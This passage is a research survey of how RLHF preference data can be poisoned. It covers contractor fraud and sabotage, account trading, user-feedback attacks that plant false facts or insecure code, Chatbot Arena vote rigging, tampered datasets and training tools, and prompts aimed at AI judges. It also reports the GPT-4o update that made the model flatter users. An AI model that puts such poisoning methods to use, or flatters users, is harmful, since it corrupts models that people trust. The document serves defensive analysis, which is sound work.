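Many annotators, though, control less of each comparison than Anthropic's early workers did. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who rate and criticise sets of ChatGPT's answers to prompts from real users. They write neither the prompts nor the answers, and they see a prompt only after they pick its task from a dashboard, so they can't easily search for a useful one. To plant a trigger, an accomplice would have to type it into ChatGPT and hope that the conversation, out of those of more than 900 million users, reached the right contractor. These contractors most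 resemble the attackers who could only swap labels. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that such an attacker had to falsify about half of the labels, chosen at random, to make a model harmful in general.

A contractor may not know which company's model the labels will affect. 凤凰网 follows a former journalist it calls Katya, a pseudonym, whose managers at Mercor referred only to "the client". She had agreed to a background check and to monitoring software on her computer. Mercor paused the project two days after she started, and then cancelled it. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler writes, in an essay excerpted by Longreads (2026), that seven projects on four platforms hired and then dropped her between February and April 2026. So one person can get into several labelling firms quite quickly, but staying on a particular project long enough to influence a particular model is much harder.

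### Honest annotators who contradict themselves

Some labels that look suspicious come from people who are trying to do the job properly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two public datasets for annotators who gave different scores to the same or very similar material. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 for harm and a reworded version at 0. The team found 281 cases in which one person had rated two prompts with the same meaning, and the scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of them.

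These inconsistencies did not cancel out. In PluriHarms, a dataset of prompts that people rated for harmfulness from 0 to 100, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed whether the majority judged the prompt harmful.

This does not show that 18.6% of preference labels are false, because the annotators were scoring single prompts, and choosing between two answers is often easier. Part of the pattern may also come from the scale, because an annotator who rates almost every dangerous request near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues don't claim that the remaining annotators were right, and they leave open whether removing the inconsistent ones would produce a better reward model.

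The result weakens the assumption that honest mistakes are random. If annotators tend to err towards leniency, the earlier calculations for random errors are too optimistic. A developer also can't conclude that an annotator who keeps passing harmful material as acceptable is poisoning the data, because many honest people lean the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues could not identify the inconsistent annotators from their backgrounds, politics or personalities, and the problem persisted among people who had passed attention checks.

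### Shortcuts

Annotators often have reasons to hurry. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a British worker, John, who over three months spent 36 hours on paid tasks and 12 on unpaid training, which took his earnings below the minimum wage. A union report on American data workers, AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, lists low wages, time pressure and unclear evaluation standards among its complaints. Payment by the task adds to the pressure. Bai and colleagues found that their Mechanical Turk workers, whom they paid this way, produced data much faster than their Upwork freelancers, but that hourly pay made it easier to encourage very good conversations.

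In recent reports, annotators' usual shortcut is to have a chatbot do the work. Two of the contractors who spoke to Cox said firms working for OpenAI had dismissed people for this, and one called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Another contractor admitted to it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said its contracts forbid using language models and that it removes anyone it catches. Some contractors are assigned to check others' work for signs of AI use, so the firms clearly consider it a regular problem.

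The damage depends on which shortcut workers take. A worker who clicks at random adds ordinary label noise. One who asks a chatbot which answer is better adds that chatbot's preferences, and if hundreds of workers ask the same chatbot, their mistakes will all reflect its biases. Workers who always pick the longer answer to avoid reading both could accidentally train the model to write longer answers, which was the goal of the RankPoison attack. That attack had to reverse at least 3% of the labels, carefully chosen, so a few lazy people in a large workforce probably wouldn't have a noticeable effect, but a habit shared by many of them could.

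### Fraud for pay

Other people try to get paid for work they haven't done, or under a false identity. In 2025 the business magazine Inc. published an investigation into one such episode at Scale AI, a large labelling firm that then worked for Google. Landymore recounts what Inc. found in the firm's internal documents in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

The documents concern Bulba Experts, a programme meant to have specialists train Google's AI systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with what the documents call spam, including "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers got paid anyway and that some who were caught came back by disguising their location. A former manager responsible for reviewing and approving work said that Scale had once "dumped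 800 spammers" into one team and that nobody verified the degrees clients required.

In a statement to Inc. quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), Scale spokesperson Joe Osborne called the story full of inaccuracies and said the firm had safeguards "to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers".

Much of both accounts could be true. A firm can pay for bad work and then throw it away, so the contractors' evidence that spammers earned money doesn't prove that Google trained on their work. But the manager's complaint that there were too few people to catch the spammers makes it hard to believe that Scale removed all the bad work. Inc. only raised the question of whether bad data had reached Google. Answering it would require the delivered files, which neither company has published.

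The spam is also a poor guide to preference poisoning, because the examples in the documents are pieces of writing rather than comparisons, and gibberish is easier to spot than a false preference. The spammers wanted to be paid for as little effort as possible and had no reason to care what Google's models learned. The episode is better evidence about access, because people who worked there said that for about a year, hundreds of unqualified contributors could get into a project for one of the world's largest AI developers, and some could return after losing their accounts.

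An attacker could also get in through the trade in worker accounts. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people buy and sell accounts on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale, and on similar sites. The trade exists largely because Outlier's pay depends on the worker's country. Someone in Kenya can earn far more through an American or Italian account, usually by giving the registered owner a share, and can hide their location by connecting through a home internet address in the account's country.

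The reporters failed to get an account. They paid a seller $70, then another $30 for a supposed "fraud extension". He then demanded $50 more and handed over nothing. In a separate test, a man who called himself Felix began to register an Outlier account with a reporter's Spanish phone number. The reporters stopped when Outlier required photo identification. Felix claimed to get ten false accounts a day ready for work, but his claim may be no more reliable than the other seller's promises.

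The better evidence came when the reporters posed as an account owner looking for workers. One man from Nairobi showed them images of his work on an Italian account, with dates, project names and the Italian internet address he had used. Another said he ran a team of workers, but Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and he couldn't work out how it had detected them. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it promptly investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts. The 40 blocked accounts partly support that statement, but they also suggest that one person managed to run 40 accounts for a while.

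One person who controls many accounts is a bigger concern for preference poisoning than many people with one account each. If one operator had a team working 40 of a firm's 1,000 equally active accounts, that team would supply 4% of the labels. If the operator told the team how to label a certain subject, the false labels would look like the independent opinions of 40 people. A firm that has several annotators judge each pair relies on those opinions being independent.

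The account traders use false identities to earn a living, so they have a strong reason to give the labels that the platform expects. One of the Kenyan workers told AlgorithmWatch that accounts get suspended for poor work, and he was proud of the quality of his own. But someone who wants to poison the data could buy or rent the same access.

### Protest

The only known admission of deliberate sabotage comes from an anonymous contractor who told Cox they had trained models for various AI companies. The contractor said they sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose to damage the training, and at other times paid no attention and chose at random. Cox does not name the companies or say how many labels were involved. There is no evidence that the contractor's choices changed any model.

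The contractor doubted that they had much effect, because hundreds of other people were rating the same kind of material, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose 300 people label equal numbers of pairs, and honest ones pick the better answer 82% of the time. If one of them picks the worse answer half the time and guesses the other half, the better answer's overall share falls from 82% to 81.8%. More than half of the team would have to do this before most labels favored the worse answer. The contractor sabotaged whatever tasks came up instead of concentrating on a trigger or chosen subject, which is about the least efficient way to poison the data.

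Even so, the contractor's account suggests that at least one annotator could falsify labels repeatedly without losing access. People who dislike AI, or who resent helping to automate their own profession, now do a good deal of the labelling. An organised group of them could do more damage, particularly if they agreed on a subject to target.

The publicly known organised protests by annotators look quite different from data poisoning. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that data workers in Kenya have formed the Data Labelers Association to fight for better conditions. They campaign openly, under their own names or the association's. Secret sabotage would be a strange tactic for a group that wants recognition and better pay, since it would give employers an argument for replacing its members. Anger about pay is therefore weak evidence of a willingness to poison data.

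### Targeted attacks and stolen data

An attacker with a specific goal, such as promoting a product or planting a backdoor, would need to join the right project, see enough relevant comparisons and falsify them consistently without drawing attention. No public report appears to describe an annotator who did this or tried to.

Such an attacker might do better to seek a job above the annotators. The former Scale manager reviewed and approved other people's contributions, and someone in that job could approve false labels or reject honest ones. These jobs don't always go to the most trustworthy people. In a news story reposted by the forum user Infrapink, a former Outlier worker says he secretly used AI for his tasks and was then promoted to a role that included catching others who did so.

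Changing the instructions could be even more effective, since honest annotators would then produce the false labels themselves. This may have been possible at Scale. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider found 85 of the firm's project documents on Google Docs, open to anyone with the link. They included instructions and training data for major clients. TechRepublic presents this as a leak of confidential material, but outsiders could also edit some of the documents. No edit meant to influence the labels has become public, and a blatant one would probably have puzzled the many people who used the file every day.

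In 2026 hackers breached Mercor, whose customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026), a report for Fortune, traces the breach to LiteLLM, widely used free software that connects applications to AI services. A group called TeamPCP hid code in LiteLLM that collected passwords and other credentials. The code was removed within hours, but Mercor said it had already affected thousands of companies. A second group, Lapsus$, later published samples of Mercor's data and claimed to have up to four terabytes of it, including source code and database records. According to unconfirmed reports, the stolen material may include some customers' datasets.

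Reports of the Mercor breach describe only copying, and there is no evidence that the intruders changed a label. To poison a model, they would have needed write access to the database, which read access doesn't necessarily include. They would also have had to change the data before Mercor delivered it, because a customer who already had a copy would train on the unaltered version. Poisoning also works only if the victim doesn't notice, and Lapsus$ is an extortion gang that makes money by announcing what it has stolen.

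That is some reassurance about this breach, but less about future ones. Some of the credentials that TeamPCP collected could in principle have allowed it to change records, depending on how each company had set up its systems. Stolen data can also help with a later attack. Somebody with a copy of a dataset could choose which labels to flip, as the most efficient laboratory attacks did, although they would still need a way to change them. Leaked instructions and staff lists might help them find one, for example by showing them how to pass the entry tests or whom to bribe.

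### How often annotators falsify labels

Press reports can establish that something has happened at least once, but they are much less useful for estimating how often it happens. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and a fourth who had committed sabotage. These four can't be used to estimate the share of saboteurs among contractors, because his articles invite workers to contact him, and those with something unusual to tell are more likely to reply. One source said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught using AI, which could mean 2% or 20%.

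Some motives are also more likely to appear in the reports than others. Firms look for AI use and dismiss people for it, which leaves behind letters and angry former workers. Account traders advertise, and a protester may want to talk once the job is over. A targeted attacker has the strongest reason to stay silent, and an employer that discovered the attack would have little reason to tell the press or its customers' competitors. The absence of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that there have been none.

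Even a good anonymous survey could miss a small number of saboteurs. If researchers asked 3,000 randomly chosen annotators whether they had ever deliberately falsified labels, and all of them truthfully said no, the real rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. That would be 30 of the 30,000 people who work through Mercor each week. Whether 30 saboteurs would matter depends on how many labels they supplied and whether they worked together.

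A researcher looking for a dishonest annotator would need to know which labels came from the same person, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the public datasets available for analysis don't reliably include that information. Labelling firms generally have it because they need it to pay people. They could measure how concentrated the labels are among workers, and how often individual workers lean in one direction on one subject, without publishing anyone's name.

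## User feedback, public votes and downloaded datasets

Developers also get preference data from people they never hired, such as users who press a thumbs-up button, visitors who vote on a public website, and strangers who upload datasets. An attacker can use any of these channels without passing an entry test or signing a contract. Product feedback is the easiest to contribute to, but users have little control over how developers use their ratings. Someone who can edit a popular dataset has much more control, though it is unclear how many commercial models depend on one.

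### From a thumbs-up to a reward

A thumbs-up rates one answer, so it doesn't form a preference pair. Developers can still train on it. One method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), uses this loss for each rated answer:

loss = 1 − sigmoid(f × τ × [log(π(answer)/π₀(answer)) − z])

Here f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, z measures how far the model has drifted overall from its starting point, and the other symbols mean the same as in DPO. Training makes the model more likely to write answers users liked and less likely to write ones they disliked.

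OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a less direct route from user feedback to a model's behavior. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. Answers written during training have no user ratings, so OpenAI presumably trains a model on past ratings to predict how users would rate them. OpenAI doesn't explain this step, or say how many ratings it uses or how it checks them.

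Ratings also influence which models OpenAI releases. Before a launch, the company gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how much they use the model. An attacker would need many accounts to have much chance of influencing this test.

Feedback helps models correct their answers, which gives developers a good reason to keep using it despite the risk. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had two models revise answers that users had criticised in real conversations. The larger model dealt with the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the user's comment and 70% when it didn't. For the smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%. Only about half of the comments were useful for training, because the rest reflected individual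 users' wishes, such as a vegan version of a recipe.

An AI judge often failed to recognise the improvement. The team tested this on answers they had deliberately corrupted, using cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the error and the one made without it did not. The judge preferred the corrected answer 81% of the time when the smaller model wrote both revisions, but only 55% of the time when the larger model did. A developer who discarded feedback whenever an AI judge disagreed with it would therefore lose many honest corrections. False feedback is hardest to catch when it concerns something the model can't work out for itself, which is also when honest feedback is most valuable.

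### Honest ratings that helped change ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it far too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their anger and doubts, and encouraged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

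The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. It also believes the ratings probably increased the flattery, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't say how much each change contributed.

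It is also unclear how new this use of ratings was. According to *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, wrote that the company had added a reward from thumbs data for the first time, and that any use of such data was risky. But OpenAI's first announcement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), mentions thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of training. Perhaps the ratings previously had a smaller or less direct role.

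The episode shows that user ratings can help change a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the developer's checks can fail to stop it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because other tests looked good and the users who tried it liked it. Those users were a poor safeguard because they probably liked being agreed with as much as the users whose ratings were used in training.

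The GPT‑4o sycophancy incident is weaker evidence about attackers. The ratings could shift the model because so many people leaned the same way. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If 1% of them rated one answer each, that would produce 5 million ratings a week, and an attacker would need to supply about 50,000 false ratings to make up 1% of the total. Changing the model's general manner would therefore take a large effort, but an attacker would need far fewer false ratings on a narrow subject that few other users rate, and fewer people would notice the change.

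### Planting a fact by upvoting it

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied an attacker who can only write prompts and rate the replies. The attacker can't write the answer that training will reward, so they must get the model to produce it. To do this, the team asked the model to choose at random between a true sentence and a false one, and gave a thumbs-up when it chose the false one. In one test, the false sentence described an invented animal called a wag as living in the African jungle.

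The choice is random so that the model writes the false sentence only some of the time. If it never did, there would be nothing to upvote, and if it always did, training could hardly make the sentence more likely. GPT-5 produced the false sentence 43% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 47%, so the prompts work on a strong model as well as a weak one. But the team tested only the prompts on GPT-5, not the training.

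The team did most of the training on Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using KTO. They mixed the poisoned examples with ordinary ones from the UltraFeedback dataset. They then asked the model about the planted subject without mentioning a random choice.

| Planted content | Poisoned examples | Type of question | Poisoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 65%, up from 5% |
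| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 81%, up from 34% |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 53% |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Open | 60% |
| Invented animal or false news | Up to 2,000 of 5,000 | Open | No clear effect |
| False claims, preliminary test | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open | 16% |

One person could rate 200 answers in under three and a half hours, at one minute per chat. Even 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones made the model choose the false financial news 73% of the time.

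The open-ended questions matter more, because people rarely give a chatbot two statements to choose between. When the team asked what a wag was, the model went back to its original answer unless a very large share of the data was poisoned. Insecure code was much easier to plant because the model could already write code that skips a security check, and training only had to make it do so more often. The earlier attacks on reward models had the same limitation.

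The attack was also much weaker under DPO. With 200 poisoned pairs out of 2,000, the effect was about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the KTO results, but their numbers don't support that. One possible reason for the difference is that KTO rewards the planted sentence directly, whereas DPO can lower its loss by making the other answer less likely.

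Unlike a real product, the simulation had no users or rating buttons. A script assembled the poisoned examples from prepared sentences and assigned the ratings. The ordinary examples didn't contradict the poisoned ones because they were unrelated to wags or the chosen headlines. Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, which makes sense when nothing contradicts them. In a real product, nobody else would rate answers about wags either, but many people would rate answers about the stock market, and their ratings could contradict the poisoned ones.

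The training method may be the most important difference. The team trained the model directly on the attacker's chats. If a developer instead uses the ratings to build a reward signal and then has the model answer ordinary prompts, the model would have to state the false fact on its own before training could reward it. Hundreds of chats that ask for a random choice between two sentences would also look odd to anyone who checked, even with the varied wording the team used. The attack is most plausible when the developer trains directly on rated chats with little filtering and the model already shows the target behaviour occasionally.

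### Rigging votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. A high rank brings publicity and customers, so a company might be tempted to cheat.

Hiding the models' names offers little protection against this. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, collected answers from 22 models to the same prompts and trained a simple program to recognise each model from the words it used. With well-chosen prompts, the program was right more than 95% of the time for most of the models. They then ran a simulation, based on 1.7 million real votes, in which an attacker voted for the target model whenever the program recognised it and otherwise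 did not vote.

| Change in rank | False votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker has to submit far more prompts than votes because the target appears in only a small share of the pairs. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to use the other pairs too. A model's score depends on the strength of the models it has beaten. Suppose the target, model A, usually beats model C. A false vote for C over a rival, B, lowers B's score and makes A's wins over C count for more.

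With 20,000 votes, this method raised the target model by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who voted only when the target appeared. Large gains took thousands of votes, although the abstract refers to rigging "only hundreds of new votes". In a more realistic simulation, where the attacker had to identify 25 models by their writing, the average gain was three to five places.

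Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues simplified the method in *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026). The attacker votes for the target when it appears, and for the worse answer when it doesn't. On a public set of about 100,000 votes, adding fewer than 2,000 false ones could move many models up two or three places, and adding 10,000 moved some up by 15.

They also tested a method that needs no false votes. If a model is unusually good in a certain language, its supporters can write all their prompts in that language and vote honestly. It would be hard to call any single vote cheating. The prompts could also distort later tests if a developer reused them to evaluate new models.

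Arena's defences make these attacks more expensive. The site already had bot detection and usage limits when Huang and colleagues contacted it in 2024, and it worked with them to add logins and tests that distinguish people from bots. The researchers estimated that an attack on an unprotected site would cost about $440, mostly to train the program that recognises the models. If the site rejected repeated prompts, each new prompt would cost the attacker about $2.20, and moving a model from fifth to fourth place would then cost around $40,000.

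Checking how people vote also helps, but a careful attacker can partly avoid detection. Huang and colleagues used a statistical test to find voters whose choices differed from those of ordinary users. It caught attackers who voted at random when the target was absent, but missed those who followed the public rankings. Publishing slightly inaccurate scores would help catch those attackers too, but would make the leaderboard less accurate. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes in which a much weaker model won, which reduced their attack's gain from about ten places to six or seven.

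When Huang and colleagues published their paper in January 2025, LMArena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its rankings. Since September 2025, it has removed votes from users with statistically anomalous patterns, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

### When votes become training data

Votes that rig a ranking affect a model's training only if a developer obtains them and uses them as preference labels, which can happen in several ways. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, planned to release 20% of its votes periodically and to give model providers early access to some of that data to improve their models. Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the company shares conversation data with providers when it tests their unreleased models, also to help improve them. Nvidia has trained a reward model partly on comparisons that Arena released.

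The data are useful for training. In an experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), raising the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The team also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, though access to the data doesn't prove that either company trained on the votes. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes parts of the paper and says the site shows the best models more often, whichever company made them.

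Votes can also influence a released model without entering its training data. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4. If a company uses such tests to choose between versions, false votes could make it choose the wrong one.

Poisoning training data is easier in one respect than rigging the ranking, because the attacker cares about what an answer says and doesn't need to identify which model wrote it. Arena also lets people compare models whose names are visible. Arena's *FAQ* says the site excludes these votes from the ranking but still collects them for research, so they could affect a model if a developer trained on them.

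Like the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis*, an Arena visitor can write the prompt but not the answers. An attacker who wanted to supply 0.5% of the 140,000 comparisons that Arena released would need 700. If the site released a random fifth of its votes, an attacker would have to cast about 3,500 to get 700 into the dataset. Arena lets people vote as often as they like, so a few people could cast that many over some weeks if the anomaly filter didn't remove their votes. The changelog describes the filter as an improvement to the rankings, so it is unclear whether the filter also cleans the data that developers receive.

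Many other public votes have nothing to do with AI when people cast them, such as the Reddit votes that Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned in their experiment. Those voters can't have meant to influence a model that didn't exist yet, but people voting on Reddit today can know that developers may use their votes.

### Datasets that anyone can copy

Researchers and developers share many preference datasets on Hugging Face, a website for AI models and data. Anyone with an account can publish a dataset there. Only the owner and people the owner authorises can change it directly, but others can suggest changes or, if the licence allows, publish their own copy. The site keeps a history of changes, but programs normally download the newest version unless the user specifies an older one.

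A copy of a dataset keeps the original's wrong labels, even after the owner corrects the original, unless somebody updates the copy. *LLM Hypnosis* used such a copy, a version of UltraFeedback that a team at Hugging Face had converted into chosen and rejected answers. A poisoned label could spread to copies in the same way and remain there after somebody finds it in the original.

An attacker could take over a dataset owner's account, persuade the owner to accept a harmful change, or publish a poisoned copy and hope that people prefer it, perhaps because it is advertised as cleaner. An attacker who controlled the files could choose which pairs to poison, as Pathmanathan and colleagues did to plant their backdoor with far fewer pairs, and could also rewrite the prompts and answers.

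On the other hand, the changes are public. A careful user can compare a dataset with an older version or with the original, and a popular dataset has many users who might notice something strange. A new copy has no earlier versions to compare, but fewer people are likely to train on it because it has no reputation.

The danger depends on who uses these datasets. Anthropic's 2022 dataset appears in most of the poisoning experiments described so far, so tampering with it would affect much research. Nvidia also trained reward models on public data, but it controls the originals of its own HelpSteer datasets. The public training summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't make clear whether any of them trains on downloaded preference labels. A small company or university group that can't afford its own annotators is much more likely to depend on such labels.

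### A training tool that changes the labels

RLHF software can alter even a clean dataset. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) imagined an attacker who publishes an RLHF tool or tampers with an existing one. A small classifier in the tool detects preference pairs on a chosen subject, and the tool swaps some of their labels before training the reward model. The tool works normally on every other subject, so most users would have no reason to distrust it.

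In the experiment, the user wanted to make a model less hateful. The data were 6,192 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, and the classifier flagged a quarter of them as containing hate speech. The tool swapped the labels on 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the flagged pairs, or between 6% and 25% of the 6,192 pairs.

Swapping every targeted label made the reward models only slightly less accurate on ordinary test pairs, with accuracy falling from 65.7% to 59.1% for one model and from 66.7% to 63.4% for the other. Swapping a quarter of them lowered accuracy by only one or two points, which a user with no clean model for comparison would be unlikely to notice.

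The effect on the language models is harder to judge. Entezami and Naseh used PPO to train three versions of GPT-2, an old model with fewer than a billion parameters, and scored the answers with a clean reward model. The scores generally fell, but not consistently, and the largest model's answers seemed mainly to get worse in quality. The study doesn't report how many answers were actually hateful. Unsurprisingly, it shows that a tool can corrupt a reward model, but it gives little idea of how much a modern chatbot would change.

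The route into the software is more realistic than the rest of the experiment. TRL, a free library for this kind of training, had more than 8 million downloads by early 2025, and probably few of its users have read all of its code. The LiteLLM breach showed that hackers can compromise a popular AI tool, at least for a few hours. But an attacker who controls the training software doesn't need to poison preference data, because they could change the model's weights directly or steal them. They might still prefer to swap labels because the damage would look like ordinary bad data, although a classifier hidden in a training library would be hard to explain if someone found it.

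### People who already try to influence chatbots

Some people want to change what chatbots say. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes the Ballot Brief, a website that one man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers about the US election. Werdmuller quotes the Washington Post, whose tests found that ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Anthropic's Claude at first relied on established voter guides but frequently linked to the site in a second round of tests.

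The Ballot Brief influences chatbots through the web pages they cite rather than through preference labels, so it can work without changing their training. It is evidence that someone wants to influence chatbots, but it also shows why a person with that motive might never try preference poisoning. Running a website doesn't require false ratings or knowledge of the training process, and the owner can check within days whether chatbots are citing it.

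## Preference labels written by AI models

A developer can ask an AI model which answer is better instead of relying on hired annotators, users or public voters. (Some annotators already secretly use AI models to choose.) No dishonest person can then falsify the labels, but every label depends on the same AI judge. Researchers have corrupted AI judges with small amounts of poisoned data. There is much less evidence that a corrupted judge would corrupt the models trained on its labels.

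### From prompts to pairs

One well-documented example is UltraFeedback, a public dataset that several of the poisoning experiments used. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) describe in *UltraFeedback* how they collected the prompts, answers and scores. Other teams then turned the scores into preference pairs.

1. The team gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations that users had shared.

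2. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to the much weaker Pythia 12B. Each model wrote one answer, with an added instruction, such as a principle about honesty, to make the answers more varied.

3. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It worked from written descriptions of each score, gave its reasons, and saw all four answers at once so that it would apply the same standard to each. In a separate request for each answer, it wrote a critique and gave an overall score out of 10.

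4. In a widely used version of the dataset, the answer with the highest overall score became the chosen one, and one of the other three, picked at random, became the rejected one, according to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025).

GPT-4 was about as reliable as a human annotator. Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of answers, some from UltraFeedback and some from other test sets. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 55% to 58% of the time. Guessing would have given 33% agreement, because a tie was a third option.

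The model that judges the answers seems to matter more than the models that write them. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared separate training sets built from the answers of the strongest, middling and weakest models in a pool, with GPT-4 as the judge. Models trained on these sets performed about equally well.

A helpful answer may be less safe than a cautious one, but a preference pair can have only one winner. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that the rule for combining the scores in the last step therefore favours some values over others.

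### An error that nobody planted

Argilla, a company that makes tools for checking training data, found a scoring mistake in UltraFeedback within about two months of its release. Its staff sorted the chosen answers by overall score and read some of those at the top. Several were bad answers with highly negative written critiques from GPT-4, yet their recorded score was usually 10 out of 10. The staff found hundreds of such cases, reported them to the dataset's makers, and later narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples.

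That is 0.8% of the 255,864 answers. An answer with a score of 10 usually becomes the chosen one, so if every faulty score belonged to a different prompt, about 3% of the preference pairs could have a bad answer marked as better. Several of the laboratory attacks worked with about that share of the data poisoned. The faulty scores had no trigger and no target, so they would have done less damage than a deliberate attack of the same size.

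A team at Hugging Face had already trained the Zephyr model on the overall scores. Argilla trained its own model, Notus, from the same starting point with almost the same recipe, but chose the winning answers by averaging the four separate ratings. *Introducing Notus* reports that this changed the chosen answer for about 30,000 of roughly 63,000 prompts. Most of those changes can't have been corrections, since only about 2,000 examples had the known fault. GPT-4 often gave its highest overall score to one answer and its highest average rating to another.

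The two models nevertheless performed almost identically. According to Argilla's *notus-7b-v1*, Zephyr scored 7.34 and Notus 7.30 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, Zephyr scored 90.6% and Notus 91.4%. If changing almost half of the chosen answers makes so little difference to these scores, general benchmarks are unlikely to reveal a few hundred false labels on one subject.

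An attacker who writes the short piece of code that converts scores to pairs could also change thousands of labels without altering any of the scores. Anyone with the original scores could detect this by repeating the conversion, but people who download only the finished pairs can't.

Many researchers do use the finished pairs. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for instance, treats the labels in Hugging Face's version as correct, apart from errors that the team added on purpose. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) checked UltraFeedback and three other general preference datasets with an independent reward model, which scored the chosen answer higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Some of the disagreements involve nearly identical answers, and in others the reward model may be wrong. Even so, a few hundred poisoned pairs would be hard to find among more than 12,000 whose labels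 already conflict with the reward model's scores.

### One judge instead of many annotators

Honest annotators can outweigh a dishonest one, but if a single AI judge labels the whole dataset, there are no other labels to offset its errors. In the earlier example of a drug with 200 honest comparisons, a biased judge would label all 200 and could get every one wrong. This can happen without an attacker, as Cui and colleagues warn that AI judges can favour answers because of their position, length or style.

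An AI judge is easier to test than thousands of human labelers. The developer can run it again on the same pairs, and if many of the new labels differ from the recorded ones, something may have changed the data. The developer can also try it on thousands of invented cases, such as pairs that differ only in which brand they recommend. Neither check would find a backdoor whose trigger the developer doesn't know.

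An attacker with no access to the judge can still supply text for it to read. A prompt in a public collection could contain instructions addressed to the judge. Since the attacker wouldn't know which models would answer, the instructions would have to favour a certain kind of content. The attacker might instead publish a model and hope that developers add it to the pool of models that answer prompts. In UltraFeedback, each model had a 4 in 17 chance of answering any given prompt, so one corrupted model would have written about 15,000 answers, though the judge would still have had to prefer them for the attack to work.

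Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *BADJUDGE* that text written to fool an AI judge is a fairly weak attack, because it often raises scores only slightly and filters can catch its unnatural sentences. They consider it more effective to poison the data used to train the judge.

### Poisoning the judge's own training data

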